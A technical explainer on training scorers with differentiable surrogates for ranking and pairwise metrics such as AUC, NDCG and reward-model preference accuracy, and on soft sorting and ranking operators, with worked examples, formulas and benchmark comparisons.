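# Turning evaluation metrics into differentiable losses, and how the trained model can diverge from the metric

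## Why common evaluation metrics give no gradient

An evaluation metric is a score people use to judge a trained machine-learning model. It may measure how often a diagnostic classifier ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, how near the top a search engine places useful pages, or how often a model that grades chatbot answers agrees with a human. These metrics count correct comparisons or depend on the order of a sorted list, so they provide no slope for a neural network to follow as it learns. Engineers therefore routinely train on a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that training minimises in place of the metric, and use the metric to judge the result. A model that does well on the surrogate does not necessarily do well on the metric, and a better score on the metric does not necessarily serve the purpose for which somebody chose it.

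### Scorers and gradient descent

The models in question are scorers, which give each item a number. These numbers determine how the items sort or compare. A search engine could in principle learn the best ordering of a results page directly, but *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021), a paper on search ranking, points out that the number of possible orderings grows factorially with the length of the list. Ten results already allow 3,628,800 orderings, so learning one number per result and sorting by it is far easier.

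A neural network computes its scores from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $w$. Training starts from a loss $L(w)$, which is low when the model does well on the training examples. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ records how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

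Here $\gamma$ is a small positive step size. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that, in practice, each step estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, because the full gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. Either way, the gradient determines the direction and length of the step. If it is zero, the parameters don't change, even when the model is poor.

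### AUC, NDCG and preference accuracy

AUC is short for "area under the ROC curve". The curve, which dates from work on military radar in the 1940s, plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the decision threshold moves. Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, show that the area has a simpler reading: it is the probability that the scorer $s$ gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives in the data, the estimate is

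$$\mathrm{AUC}(s)=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbb{1}\big[s(x_i^+)>s(x_j^-)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random scores get about 0.5.

Unlike AUC, the more familiar error rate depends only on which side of a threshold each example falls. In *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (2003), Cortes and Mohri observed that reordering the examples above the threshold leaves the error rate unchanged, while the AUC changes whenever a positive and a negative swap places. The two metrics can therefore rank methods differently. On a dataset of yeast proteins, their preferred method reached an AUC of 78.5% with an accuracy of only 45.3%, while a rival method had a lower AUC of 73.3% but an accuracy of 71.1%.

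NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is the usual metric for search results, where relevance comes in grades and the top of the list matters most. Let $r_j$ be the relevance label of the item that the scorer puts in position $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{2^{r_j}-1}{\log_2(j+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{largest possible }\mathrm{DCG@}k}$$

The numerator in the sum is the gain, which is 0, 1, 3 or 7 for a label of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Dividing by the logarithm applies the discount, which multiplies the gain by 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang et al., 2013) says the original reason for discounting was that users are less likely to look at an item the lower it ranks. Normalisation divides the sum by its value for the ideal ordering, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The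 cutoff $k$ discards everything below position $k$.

Suppose a scorer ranks three pages whose labels, from top to bottom, are 3, 0, 1. The DCG is 7 + 0 + 0.5 = 7.5. The ideal order 3, 1, 0 would give 7.63, so NDCG is 0.983. If the first two pages swap, NDCG drops to 0.644, and NDCG@1, which measures only the top result, drops from 1 to 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that NDCG with the logarithmic discount and no cutoff tends to 1 for every scorer, good or bad, as the number of items grows. They also prove that it can still distinguish substantially different scorers. A value of 0.95 on a long list is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other scorers get on the same list.

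Preference accuracy belongs to the training of language models. A reward model is a scorer of responses: developers train it on pairs in which a judge, often human, chose one response $y^+$ over another $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$, and then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define its accuracy over a set $S$ of such pairs as

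$$\mathrm{acc}_S(s)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[s(x,y^+)>s(x,y^-)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[s(x,y^+)=s(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. A proprietary model picked the winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, while a public model did so in 70.8% of the mathematics pairs and 57.3% of the coding pairs. Benchmarks often add stricter counts. In *RMGAP* (2026), for example, best-of-N accuracy gives credit only when the right response outscores all three competitors.

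AUC and preference accuracy have the same formula, apart from how they treat ties. Both measure the fraction of pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the item that should have it. For AUC, the pairs are all combinations of a positive and a negative, so a perfect score is always possible in principle, by scoring every positive 1 and every negative 0. Preference pairs instead come from judges, who may disagree with one another or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When that happens, no scorer can get every pair right.

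### Where the gradient goes

When the three pages have scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, NDCG is 0.983. It stays there if the second page's score rises to 1.99, but drops straight to 0.644 if that score rises to 2.01. Pairwise metrics also change in jumps. On *DualEval*'s 195 coding pairs, accuracy changes only when a pair changes order, in steps of about half a percentage point.

The cause is the comparison itself. The function $\mathbb{1}[u>0]$ is a step, with slope zero everywhere except at $u=0$, where it jumps and has no slope. A metric $M$ depends on the parameters only through the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, so the chain rule gives

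$$\nabla_w M=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_i}\,\nabla_w s_i$$

The second factor in each term can be nonzero, because the network's scores change with its parameters. But the first factor is zero whenever no two scores tie, so the whole sum is zero. Sorting the scores does not avoid this, because NDCG uses the ranks rather than the sorted values. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the sorted values, which change as the scores change, from the ranks, which are whole numbers and stay constant until two items swap.

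*StochasticRank* (Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova, 2020) puts this in a general form. The $n$ scores of a list are a point in $n$-dimensional space. The places where two scores tie cut the space into regions, one for each ordering, and a ranking metric is constant inside each region. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number also leaves the metric unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that NDCG stays the same under any change of scores that preserves their order. A surrogate loss usually does change in these cases.

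At the boundaries between regions, two items have the same score, and the metric's value depends on how it treats ties. Neural networks rarely give two different items exactly the same score, but decision trees, which many ranking systems still use, do so all the time. Yang and Ying's formula for AUC counts a tied pair as 0 and Razin and colleagues' formula counts it as one half, so a scorer that assigns every item the same number gets 0 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. For ranking metrics, Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova recommend the pessimistic rule, which places the less relevant of two tied items first, partly because it pushes the training algorithm away from ties.

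The flatness comes from computing the metric on a finite sample. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) argues that for a linear classifier, the expected error and expected ranking loss over the whole population the data come from are often smooth functions of the parameters. With infinitely many pairs, a small change in the parameters always reorders a few of them. But training uses only a finite sample, on which the metric still changes in steps.

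### A lower loss with a worse metric

The commonest remedy replaces the step with a curve. For a pair in which the first item should score higher, call the difference of the two scores the margin, $m$. The logistic loss of the pair is

$$\ell(m)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

The pairwise logistic loss is large when a pair is in the wrong order and small when the right item scores much higher, and its slope is never zero. Yang and Ying list it among eleven pairwise surrogates for AUC. Reward models are usually trained on the same function, called the Bradley–Terry loss after a 1952 model of paired comparisons.

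A small example with one positive and ten negatives shows what can be lost when a differentiable loss replaces the metric. Scorer A scores the positive 0.1 higher than nine of the negatives and 0.1 lower than the tenth. Scorer B scores it 3 higher than eight of the negatives and 0.5 lower than the other two.

| Scorer | Margins | AUC | Mean logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine of +0.1, one of −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.654 |
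| B | eight of +3, two of −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.234 |
| A, scores multiplied by 22 | nine of +2.2, one of −2.2 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

A is the better scorer by AUC but much worse by the loss. It barely improves on giving every example the same score, which would produce a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A correctly ordered pair with a margin of 0.1 still has a loss of 0.644, whereas one with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.049. B's eight wide margins therefore outweigh its two errors, which have a loss of 0.974 each. The same result holds if the ten comparisons are treated as preference pairs, although the metric then has a different name.

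Rescaling A's scores leaves its AUC unchanged, but it cannot bring A's loss below B's, as the third row shows. If every margin of A grows by the same factor, the loss is lowest when the margins reach ln 9, about 2.2. At that point it is 0.325, still well above B's 0.234. Increasing the margins further would raise the loss on A's one misordered pair by more than it lowered the total loss on the nine correct pairs. Gradient descent on this loss, given a choice between these two scorers, would therefore end with B at any scale of A.

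The loss still loosely constrains the metric. Every misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so a scorer with a mean loss of 0.234 can have at most 34% of its pairs in the wrong order. B has 20%. A mean loss close enough to zero therefore guarantees an AUC close to 1, and a scorer that put the positive above all ten negatives by 3 would have both a lower loss and a higher AUC than B. But real models usually end up with some errors they cannot remove. In that range, as Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova remark of methods that minimise an upper bound of this kind, the best point for the bound may be far from the best point for the metric.

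### Two gaps, and an ordinary one

B falls short on AUC even though its surrogate loss is low. This kind of shortfall is called the loss-to-metric gap. If the model cannot represent a scorer that is best on both the loss and the metric, the gap would remain even with unlimited computing time.

A second gap, the metric-to-aim gap, is the difference between an improvement on the metric and an improvement in what the metric was meant to measure. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski describe a ranking metric as one "chosen to correlate with user satisfaction", but a correlation that held among earlier search engines may fail for one trained heavily to improve the metric. Similarly, a reward model that agrees with human judges more often might still produce a worse chatbot when developers train on its scores. Making the surrogate match the metric more closely does not close this gap.

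Both gaps are distinct from the ordinary gap between training data and fresh data, which affects every learned model. Training minimises the average loss over a fixed set of examples, while the developer cares about the average over all the data the model will encounter. This gap was small when Razin and colleagues trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. The models ordered every training pair correctly, and between 98% and 99.3% of test pairs. A model with a small gap of this kind can still have large gaps of the other two kinds.

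Researchers disagree about how to handle metrics that give no gradient. Some, including Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, favor smoothing the metric's jumps to approximate it as closely as possible, then training on the smoothed version. Others ask only that the surrogate loss be consistent, meaning that minimizing it with unlimited data also optimizes the metric, even if the two functions look different. Others would keep certain metrics out of training so that they remain an independent check on the finished model.

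## How sorting and ranking are made differentiable

Ranks stay constant until two items swap, so they pass no gradient back to the scores. The most direct remedy is to replace the sort with a function whose output changes gradually with the scores. Some of these functions return soft ranks, which are fractional positions such as 1.6. Others return a soft permutation, which can reorder relevance labels as well as scores. Almost all have a temperature $\tau$ that controls the amount of smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the output approaches that of the exact sort and the gradient disappears again.

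The three pages from the earlier example show how these functions differ. Their scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, so their exact ranks are 1, 2 and 3.

### Soft ranks from pairwise comparisons

An item's rank is one plus the number of items that outscore it. In 2010 Qin, Liu and Li proposed counting with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, in place of the step:

$$\tilde r_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

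At $\tau=1$, the second page adds 0.48 to the first page's rank because their scores nearly tie, and the distant third page adds 0.15. The first page's soft rank is therefore 1.63. These soft ranks always keep the items in the right order, and they have the right total because the two sigmoids for each pair add up to 1. However, the method compares every pair, so its running time grows with the square of the list length, $O(n^2)$.

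Two years earlier, Taylor and colleagues had smoothed ranks by adding noise to the scores. Prillo and Eisenschlos (2020), in *SoftSort*, credit their method, SoftRank, as the first relaxed ranking operator. It takes the average rank over Gaussian noise $z$:

$$\tilde r=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{rank}(s+\tau z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

With $\tau=1$, the second page ranks above the first 47% of the time. The average rank depends only on such pairwise probabilities, so computing it alone would take no more time than the sum of sigmoids. But NDCG applies a different discount at each position, so its expected value depends on each item's probability of landing in each position. SoftRank computes these probabilities by adding an item's competitors one at a time and updating all $n$ positions after each one. Doing this for every item takes $O(n^3)$ time.

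Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, avoid the pairwise cost with a different curve, the cumulative distribution of the Laplace distribution:

$$\mathrm{Lap}(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^{u} & u\le 0\\[2pt] 1-\tfrac12 e^{-u} & u>0\end{cases}$$

The Laplace cumulative distribution function is shaped much like a sigmoid, but it uses a single exponential on each side of zero. The exponential of a score difference splits into a product with one factor per item, which a sigmoid does not. If item $j$ scores below item $i$, it contributes $\tfrac12 e^{s_j/\tau}\,e^{-s_i/\tau}$ to $i$'s rank. The algorithm can therefore sort the scores once, keep a running total of the first factor from the lowest score upwards, and multiply that total by the second factor at each item. A second pass from the top handles the items that score higher. The sort takes $O(n\log n)$ time, the two passes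 take $O(n)$, and memory use is $O(n)$.

LapSum also has a closed-form inverse, which gives a soft way to select the top $k$ items. The inverse finds the threshold $b$ at which the values $\mathrm{Lap}((s_i-b)/\tau)$ add up to $k$, and each value is the degree to which its item is selected. For $k=1$ and $\tau=1$, the three pages get 0.48, 0.43 and 0.09.

### Projection onto the permutahedron

In 2020, Blondel and colleagues used geometry to achieve the same $O(n\log n)$ running time. The ranks of three items can be treated as a point with three coordinates, so the six possible orderings give six points, such as (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The coordinates of each point add up to 6, so all six points lie in one plane, where they form the corners of a hexagon. For $n$ items, the corresponding shape is the permutahedron, the smallest convex shape that contains the points for all $n!$ orderings.

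Exact ranking picks the corner $r$ with the smallest value of $\sum_i s_i r_i$, since the lowest rank number has to go with the highest score. As the scores change, the best corner stays put and then jumps. Blondel and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, which turns the task into finding the nearest point of the permutahedron $\mathcal P$ to $-s/\tau$:

$$\tilde r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal P}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\,r+\frac{s}{\tau}\Big\|^2$$

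The nearest point can lie on an edge or inside the shape, and there it slides as the scores move.

The method finds this point without listing the $n!$ corners. It sorts the scores and then solves an isotonic regression, which fits a sequence that never increases to a given list of numbers. The standard algorithm runs along the list and replaces any two neighbours that are in the wrong order with their average. Averaged neighbours form a block, and blocks that are out of order merge. This gives an exact answer in linear time, so the sort dominates the running time. The same blocks determine the gradient. An item's soft rank responds only to the scores in its block, so passing a gradient back also takes linear time.

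For the three pages at $\tau=1$, the first two form a block with soft ranks of 1.45 and 1.55. The third page is in its own block with a rank of exactly 3, and a small change in its score does not change any rank. If every gap between neighbouring scores exceeds $\tau$, each block contains one item, and the method returns the exact ranks with a gradient of zero. A sum of sigmoids, by contrast, always has a nonzero gradient, though it may be extremely small.

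| Soft ranks of the three pages | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of sigmoids | 1.63, 1.69, 2.68 | 1.12, 1.88, 3.00 |
| Average over Gaussian noise | 1.59, 1.66, 2.76 | 1.08, 1.92, 3.00 |
| LapSum | 1.54, 1.65, 2.81 | 1.07, 1.93, 3.00 |
| Permutahedron projection | 1.45, 1.55, 3.00 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 |

The projection can return soft ranks or softly sorted scores, but not a soft record of which item moved to which position. For that reason, *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) calls the projection "rather unsuitable" when the training signal is a known correct ordering.

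### NeuralSort and SoftSort

A permutation matrix records where sorting puts each item. It is a square grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in every row and every column. The 1 in row $i$ marks the item that goes in position $i$. Multiplying the matrix by the list of scores sorts the scores, and multiplying it by the list of labels puts the labels in the same order.

Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced NeuralSort, which replaces each row with a set of positive weights that add up to 1:

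$$\hat P_{i,\cdot}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(n+1-2i)\,s-A\mathbf 1}{\tau}\right),\qquad A_{jk}=|s_j-s_k|$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so $A\mathbf 1$ lists each item's total distance from all the others. The softmax function exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain the formula through the median, which is the item with the smallest total distance from the rest. The term $-A\mathbf 1$ alone would select the median in every row. The other term gives more weight to high scores in the early rows and to low scores in the late ones, by just enough to select the right item in each row.

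For the three pages, the numerator is (2.2, 2.1, −2.7) in the first row, (−1.8, −1.7, −3.3) in the second and (−5.8, −5.5, −3.9) in the third. The largest entries in these rows belong to the first, second and third pages respectively, as they should. At $\tau=1$ the softmax turns the first row into weights of 0.523, 0.473 and 0.004.

The largest weight in each row always falls on a different item, so picking the item with the largest weight in each row recovers the exact sort at any temperature. *PiRank* (2020) uses this property to extract the top $k$ items, since the first $k$ rows always give $k$ different ones. But the columns need not add up to 1. In the three-page example at $\tau=1$, they add up to 1.06, 1.10 and 0.84, so the first two pages get too much total weight and the third too little.

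SoftSort, by Prillo and Eisenschlos, also gives a row of weights for each position, but it sorts the scores first. If $s_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest score, then

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{e^{-|s_{[i]}-s_j|/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-|s_{[i]}-s_k|/\tau}}$$

An item gets more weight in row $i$ the closer its score is to the $i$th score in sorted order. The exact sort inside the formula doesn't block gradients, because sorted scores change with the inputs, unlike ranks, which are piecewise constant. The first row is the softmax of the scores, and the operator takes three lines of code. It shares three properties with NeuralSort: it needs $O(n^2)$ time, each row has its largest entry in a different column, and the columns need not sum to 1.

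Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski published a small test of NeuralSort on six items, with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.01, 0.65 and 0.3 and labels of 4, 2, 1, 0, 4 and 3. The table shows the labels after sorting by score. The SoftSort values are computed from its formula.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sort | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| NeuralSort, $\tau=0.1$ | 4.00 | 3.89 | 2.82 | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 14.00 |
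| SoftSort, $\tau=0.1$ | 3.94 | 3.78 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 13.97 |
| NeuralSort, $\tau=1$ | 3.39 | 2.98 | 2.50 | 2.02 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 13.78 |
| SoftSort, $\tau=1$ | 2.65 | 2.56 | 2.35 | 2.22 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 13.90 |

At $\tau=0.1$ both operators stay close to the exact sort. At $\tau=1$ SoftSort nearly flattens the list, while NeuralSort still separates the top from the bottom. The same temperature therefore smooths by different amounts in the two formulas. In the NeuralSort row for $\tau=1$, the total relevance falls to 13.78 (the paper prints 10.388, which leaves out the first value). Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski warn that this drift in the total can distort a smoothed NDCG near the points where the true metric jumps.

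Sinkhorn scaling corrects the matrix by dividing each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeating, since fixing the columns slightly changes the row sums. The scaling stops after 30 rounds, or earlier if every row and column sum is within a millionth of 1. Each item then contributes a total weight of 1, and the labels again add up to 14.

### Optimal transport

*Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (Cuturi, Teboul and Vert, 2019) also uses Sinkhorn scaling, as the core of an operator built from a transport problem. The problem is to move equal piles of sand, one at each score on a number line, to $n$ destinations $y_1<\dots<y_n$ while minimizing the total squared distance. The best plan sends the lowest score's pile to the first destination, the next to the second, and so on, so solving the problem sorts the scores. For example, with scores of 0.2 and 0.9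 and destinations at 0 and 1, keeping the order gives a total squared distance of 0.05, while swapping the destinations gives 1.45.

The cheapest plan still jumps when two scores swap. Cuturi and colleagues smooth it by rewarding plans that spread each pile over several destinations:

$$P_\tau=\arg\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}-\tau H(P),\qquad C_{ij}=(y_j-s_i)^2$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is larger when $P$ spreads the sand more evenly. The solution has the form $P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\tau}\,v_j$, and Sinkhorn scaling finds the factors $u$ and $v$. In the two-score example, the higher score sends 67% of its pile to the upper destination at $\tau=1$ and 99.9% at $\tau=0.1$. These fractions are the sigmoids of 0.7 and 7, which are the score gap divided by each temperature. Paulus and colleagues show that the method reduces to a sigmoid when there are two items and the destinations are 0 and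 1.

Multiplying the plan by $n$ gives a doubly stochastic matrix, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The same matrix therefore gives both soft ranks and softly sorted values, and the softly sorted values have the same total as the original values. But two rows can have their largest weight on the same item, so picking the largest entry in each row no longer guarantees a valid ordering.

The computation takes $O(nm\ell)$ operations for $m$ destinations and $\ell$ rounds of scaling. A full sort needs $m=n$, but a soft median or other quantile needs only three destinations. Cuturi and colleagues rarely needed more than 100 rounds, although smaller temperatures require more. They usually set $\tau$ to 0.01 or 0.001 after squashing the scores into the range 0 to 1. *A Linear Complexity Algorithm for Optimal Transport Problem with Log-type Cost* (2025) proposes an algorithm with lower complexity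 for one family of transport costs and applies it to this ranking operator.

SoftSort is a shortcut for solving the same problem. According to Paulus and colleagues, it uses the sorted scores themselves as the targets and normalises the rows once, whereas the full method alternates between normalising rows and columns until the values converge.

### Differentiable sorting networks

A sorting network is a classical algorithm, unrelated to neural networks, that sorts by a fixed schedule of comparisons. Each comparison takes two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision* (2021) makes each swap partial. For two values $a$ and $b$, with $p=\sigma((a-b)/\tau)$,

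$$\widetilde{\max}(a,b)=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,\qquad \widetilde{\min}(a,b)=(1-p)\,a+p\,b$$

*Differentiable Top-k Classification Learning* (2022) describes this as adding noise from a logistic distribution to the values before each comparison, which makes it similar to SoftRank. Each layer of swaps is a doubly stochastic matrix, and multiplying the layers together gives a soft permutation matrix for the whole sort.

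The amount of computation a sorting network needs depends on which elements it compares at each step. An odd-even network compares neighbours in alternating pairs and needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons. A bitonic network merges short sorted runs into longer ones and needs only $O(n\log^2 n)$ comparisons. Recording the soft permutation matrix adds a factor of $n$ to the computation, since each swap then mixes two whole rows.

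With partial swaps, the soft minimum can fall when one of its inputs rises, which a true minimum never does. With $\tau=1$, the soft minimum of 0 and 2 is 0.24, while that of 0 and 3 is 0.14. A gradient step meant to raise the smallest value could therefore lower the larger input. *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks* (2022) introduces networks in which no output falls when an input rises. Paulus and colleagues describe a similar problem in any soft sort that multiplies a soft permutation matrix by the scores. Their software has an option that removes the effect by holding the matrix fixed while computing the gradient.

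### Current software, speed and accuracy

In March 2026, Paulus and colleagues released SoftJAX and SoftTorch, which collect most of these operators. These libraries extend JAX and PyTorch, which compute gradients automatically. A programmer can replace a function such as `jnp.argmax` with `sj.argmax` and choose a method, a temperature and a degree of smoothness. SoftJAX offers six methods for sorting: optimal transport, SoftSort, NeuralSort, the permutahedron projection, a bitonic sorting network, and SmoothSort, a new and fully smooth variant of the projection. The libraries leave out methods that rely on random noise, and SoftJAX's sorting methods do not include LapSum.

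By default, SoftJAX uses NeuralSort for sorting, ranking and medians, with a smoothed absolute value that removes the kinks at ties. It uses SoftSort to find a maximum, which needs only one row and therefore takes $O(n)$ time. SoftJAX also processes the rows of large matrices in chunks, so memory grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$, but the running time does not improve.

By default, the effect of the temperature $\tau$ depends on the scale of the scores. In the formulas for soft ranks, NeuralSort and SoftSort, multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by 10, so a network could undo the smoothing by producing larger scores. The libraries can prevent this by standardising the scores and squashing them into the range from 0 to 1, as Cuturi and colleagues did. Temperatures are still not comparable between methods or list lengths. For such comparisons, Paulus and colleagues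 recommend measuring how evenly the weights are spread in the soft permutation matrix and adjusting $\tau$ so that this measure matches.

They timed several soft sorting methods, including their gradients, on an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card. For 4,096 values, the sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about 3.8 times as long as the exact sort. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort 37. SmoothSort and optimal transport were the slowest. The permutahedron projection used the least memory, at 420 kilobytes.

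Older timings depend heavily on hardware and code. Prillo and Eisenschlos found SoftSort about six times as fast as the original NeuralSort program at $n=4000$, on batches of twenty lists. After they improved the NeuralSort code, it took 40% longer than SoftSort on a GPU and 80% longer on a CPU. Blondel and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for 600 epochs (passes through the data). Training took 29 hours with optimal transport, 21 with the projection, and 16 with the sum of sigmoids, despite its $O(n^2)$ running time. With just 100 scores to rank, comparing all pairs on a GPU was faster than running the projection on a CPU.

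Longer lists reversed that advantage. When gradients were computed on batches of 128 lists, optimal transport ran out of memory at $n=1000$ and the sum of sigmoids at $n=2500$, while the projection's running time barely changed up to $n=5000$, the largest size tested. Struski and colleagues report that LapSum matches or beats its competitors in time and memory. However, their comparison excludes the projection, because it returns no probabilities, and SoftSort, which they say failed on some random inputs. It therefore doesn't show whether LapSum or the projection, both $O(n\log n)$, is faster.

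Several papers measure accuracy with the same test. A neural network is given $n$ images of handwritten four-digit numbers and has to sort them, having learned only from correct orderings. The table gives the percentage of lists the network sorts perfectly.

| Reported by | Operator | $n=3$ | $n=5$ | $n=7$ | $n=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuturi and colleagues | NeuralSort | 91.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 9.7 |
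| Cuturi and colleagues | Optimal transport | 92.8 | 81.1 | 65.6 | 12.6 |
| Prillo and Eisenschlos | NeuralSort | 92.1 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 25.3 |
| Prillo and Eisenschlos | SoftSort | 91.8 | 79.6 | 66.6 | 25.6 |
| Struski and colleagues | NeuralSort | 93.0 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 38.6 |
| Struski and colleagues | LapSum | 93.1 | 84.2 | 73.0 | 31.6 |

NeuralSort's reported result for fifteen numbers ranges from 9.7% to 38.6% across papers, far more than the difference between operators within any one paper. Prillo and Eisenschlos trained for 100 epochs, as Cuturi and colleagues had, but raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.005 and used much higher temperatures. These changes put NeuralSort ahead of the published optimal transport result at $n=15$. They did not retune optimal transport, so it is unclear where it would rank if they had. Struski and colleagues took their NeuralSort figures from Grover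 and colleagues' original paper, and on those figures LapSum leads for short lists but trails from $n=7$ onwards.

The choice of operator can still matter when the training signal is weak. Struski and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with a loss that only rewarded placing the right class somewhere in the top five. The right class was in the top five for 86.8% of images with LapSum and 87.0% with optimal transport, but only 5.1% with SoftSort, about the same as random guessing. When the loss gave equal weight to top-one through top-five placements, SoftSort reached 82.4%, and the other operators scored between 86.0% and 87.1%.

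Smoothing is also less important for sorted values than for ranks. Blondel and colleagues tested a regression method that sorts the errors and ignores the largest ones, so that corrupted data points affect the fit less. The exact, unsmoothed sort worked well on all their datasets.

### Gradients that leave the sort exact

A program may need the exact sort while it runs, for instance because the next step can't use half-sorted items. Straight-through estimation computes the output with the exact function and the gradient with a soft one, so the gradient is not the slope of the function that produced the output.

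Paulus and colleagues point out that this method can fail when a program multiplies two quantities, $f$ and $g$, and applies the straight-through trick to each separately. The product rule gives the gradient $f\,\nabla g_\tau+g\,\nabla f_\tau$, where $f$ and $g$ are the exact values and $f_\tau$ and $g_\tau$ the soft ones. If both exact values are zero, the gradient vanishes again. Applying the trick once, to the whole product, avoids this.

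Another approach needs no soft sort at all. It makes the output random and improves the metric's average value. Let $q_w(z)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $w$ produces the output $z$, such as an ordering of a list, and let $M(z)$ be any metric. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_w\,\mathbb E_{z\sim q_w}[M(z)]&=\sum_z M(z)\,\nabla_w q_w(z)\\&=\sum_z q_w(z)\,M(z)\,\nabla_w\ln q_w(z)=\mathbb E_{z\sim q_w}\big[M(z)\,\nabla_w\ln q_w(z)\big]\end{aligned}$$

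The second line uses the identity $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\ln q$. To estimate the gradient, a program samples outputs, multiplies each one's metric value by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. It uses only the metric's value, so the metric can involve counting, sorting or a human judge. When the random output is a language model's response, $q_w$ is called the policy and the formula is called a policy gradient.

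For rankings, $q_w$ is often the Plackett–Luce distribution, which fills the list from the top. It draws each item with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$ among the items still left:

$$q(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{z_i}}}{\sum_{k\ge i}e^{s_{z_k}}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the item in position $i$. This probability changes smoothly with the scores, even though every sampled list is an exact ordering.

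The drawback is high variance. Suppose the first two of the three pages have equal scores, and the third scores so low that it almost always comes last. NDCG is then 0.983 or 0.644, each half of the time. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the gap between the first two scores is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The gradient estimate from a single sample is the product of the two, either 0.49 or −0.32. The average, 0.085, is correct, but the standard deviation is 0.41. Even with only two likely orderings, it would take about 2,300 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

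Subtracting a constant baseline from the metric reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average, because $\mathbb E[\nabla\ln q]$ is zero. With the mean NDCG of 0.81 as the baseline, both samples in this example give 0.085, so the variance is zero. Real problems have many possible outputs, and no baseline removes all the variance. Grover and colleagues call the plain estimator impractical for most cases of this kind.

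Random perturbation puts the noise on the scores instead. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, run an exact solver, such as a sorting routine or a shortest-path program, on many noisy copies of its input and average the answers. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) places this technique within a wider effort to train through discrete steps, including clustering and physical simulation. For ranks, the average is the quantity that SoftRank defines, but estimated from samples. With Gaussian noise, the score-function formula becomes

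$$\nabla_s\,\mathbb E\big[M(s+\tau z)\big]=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[M(s+\tau z)\,z\big]$$

The gradient exists even though $M$ is flat almost everywhere, because some noisy copies fall on the other side of a jump. Dividing by $\tau$ makes the estimates noisier as the perturbations shrink. The result is also the gradient of the metric averaged over the noise, whereas a search engine normally sorts its scores without noise.

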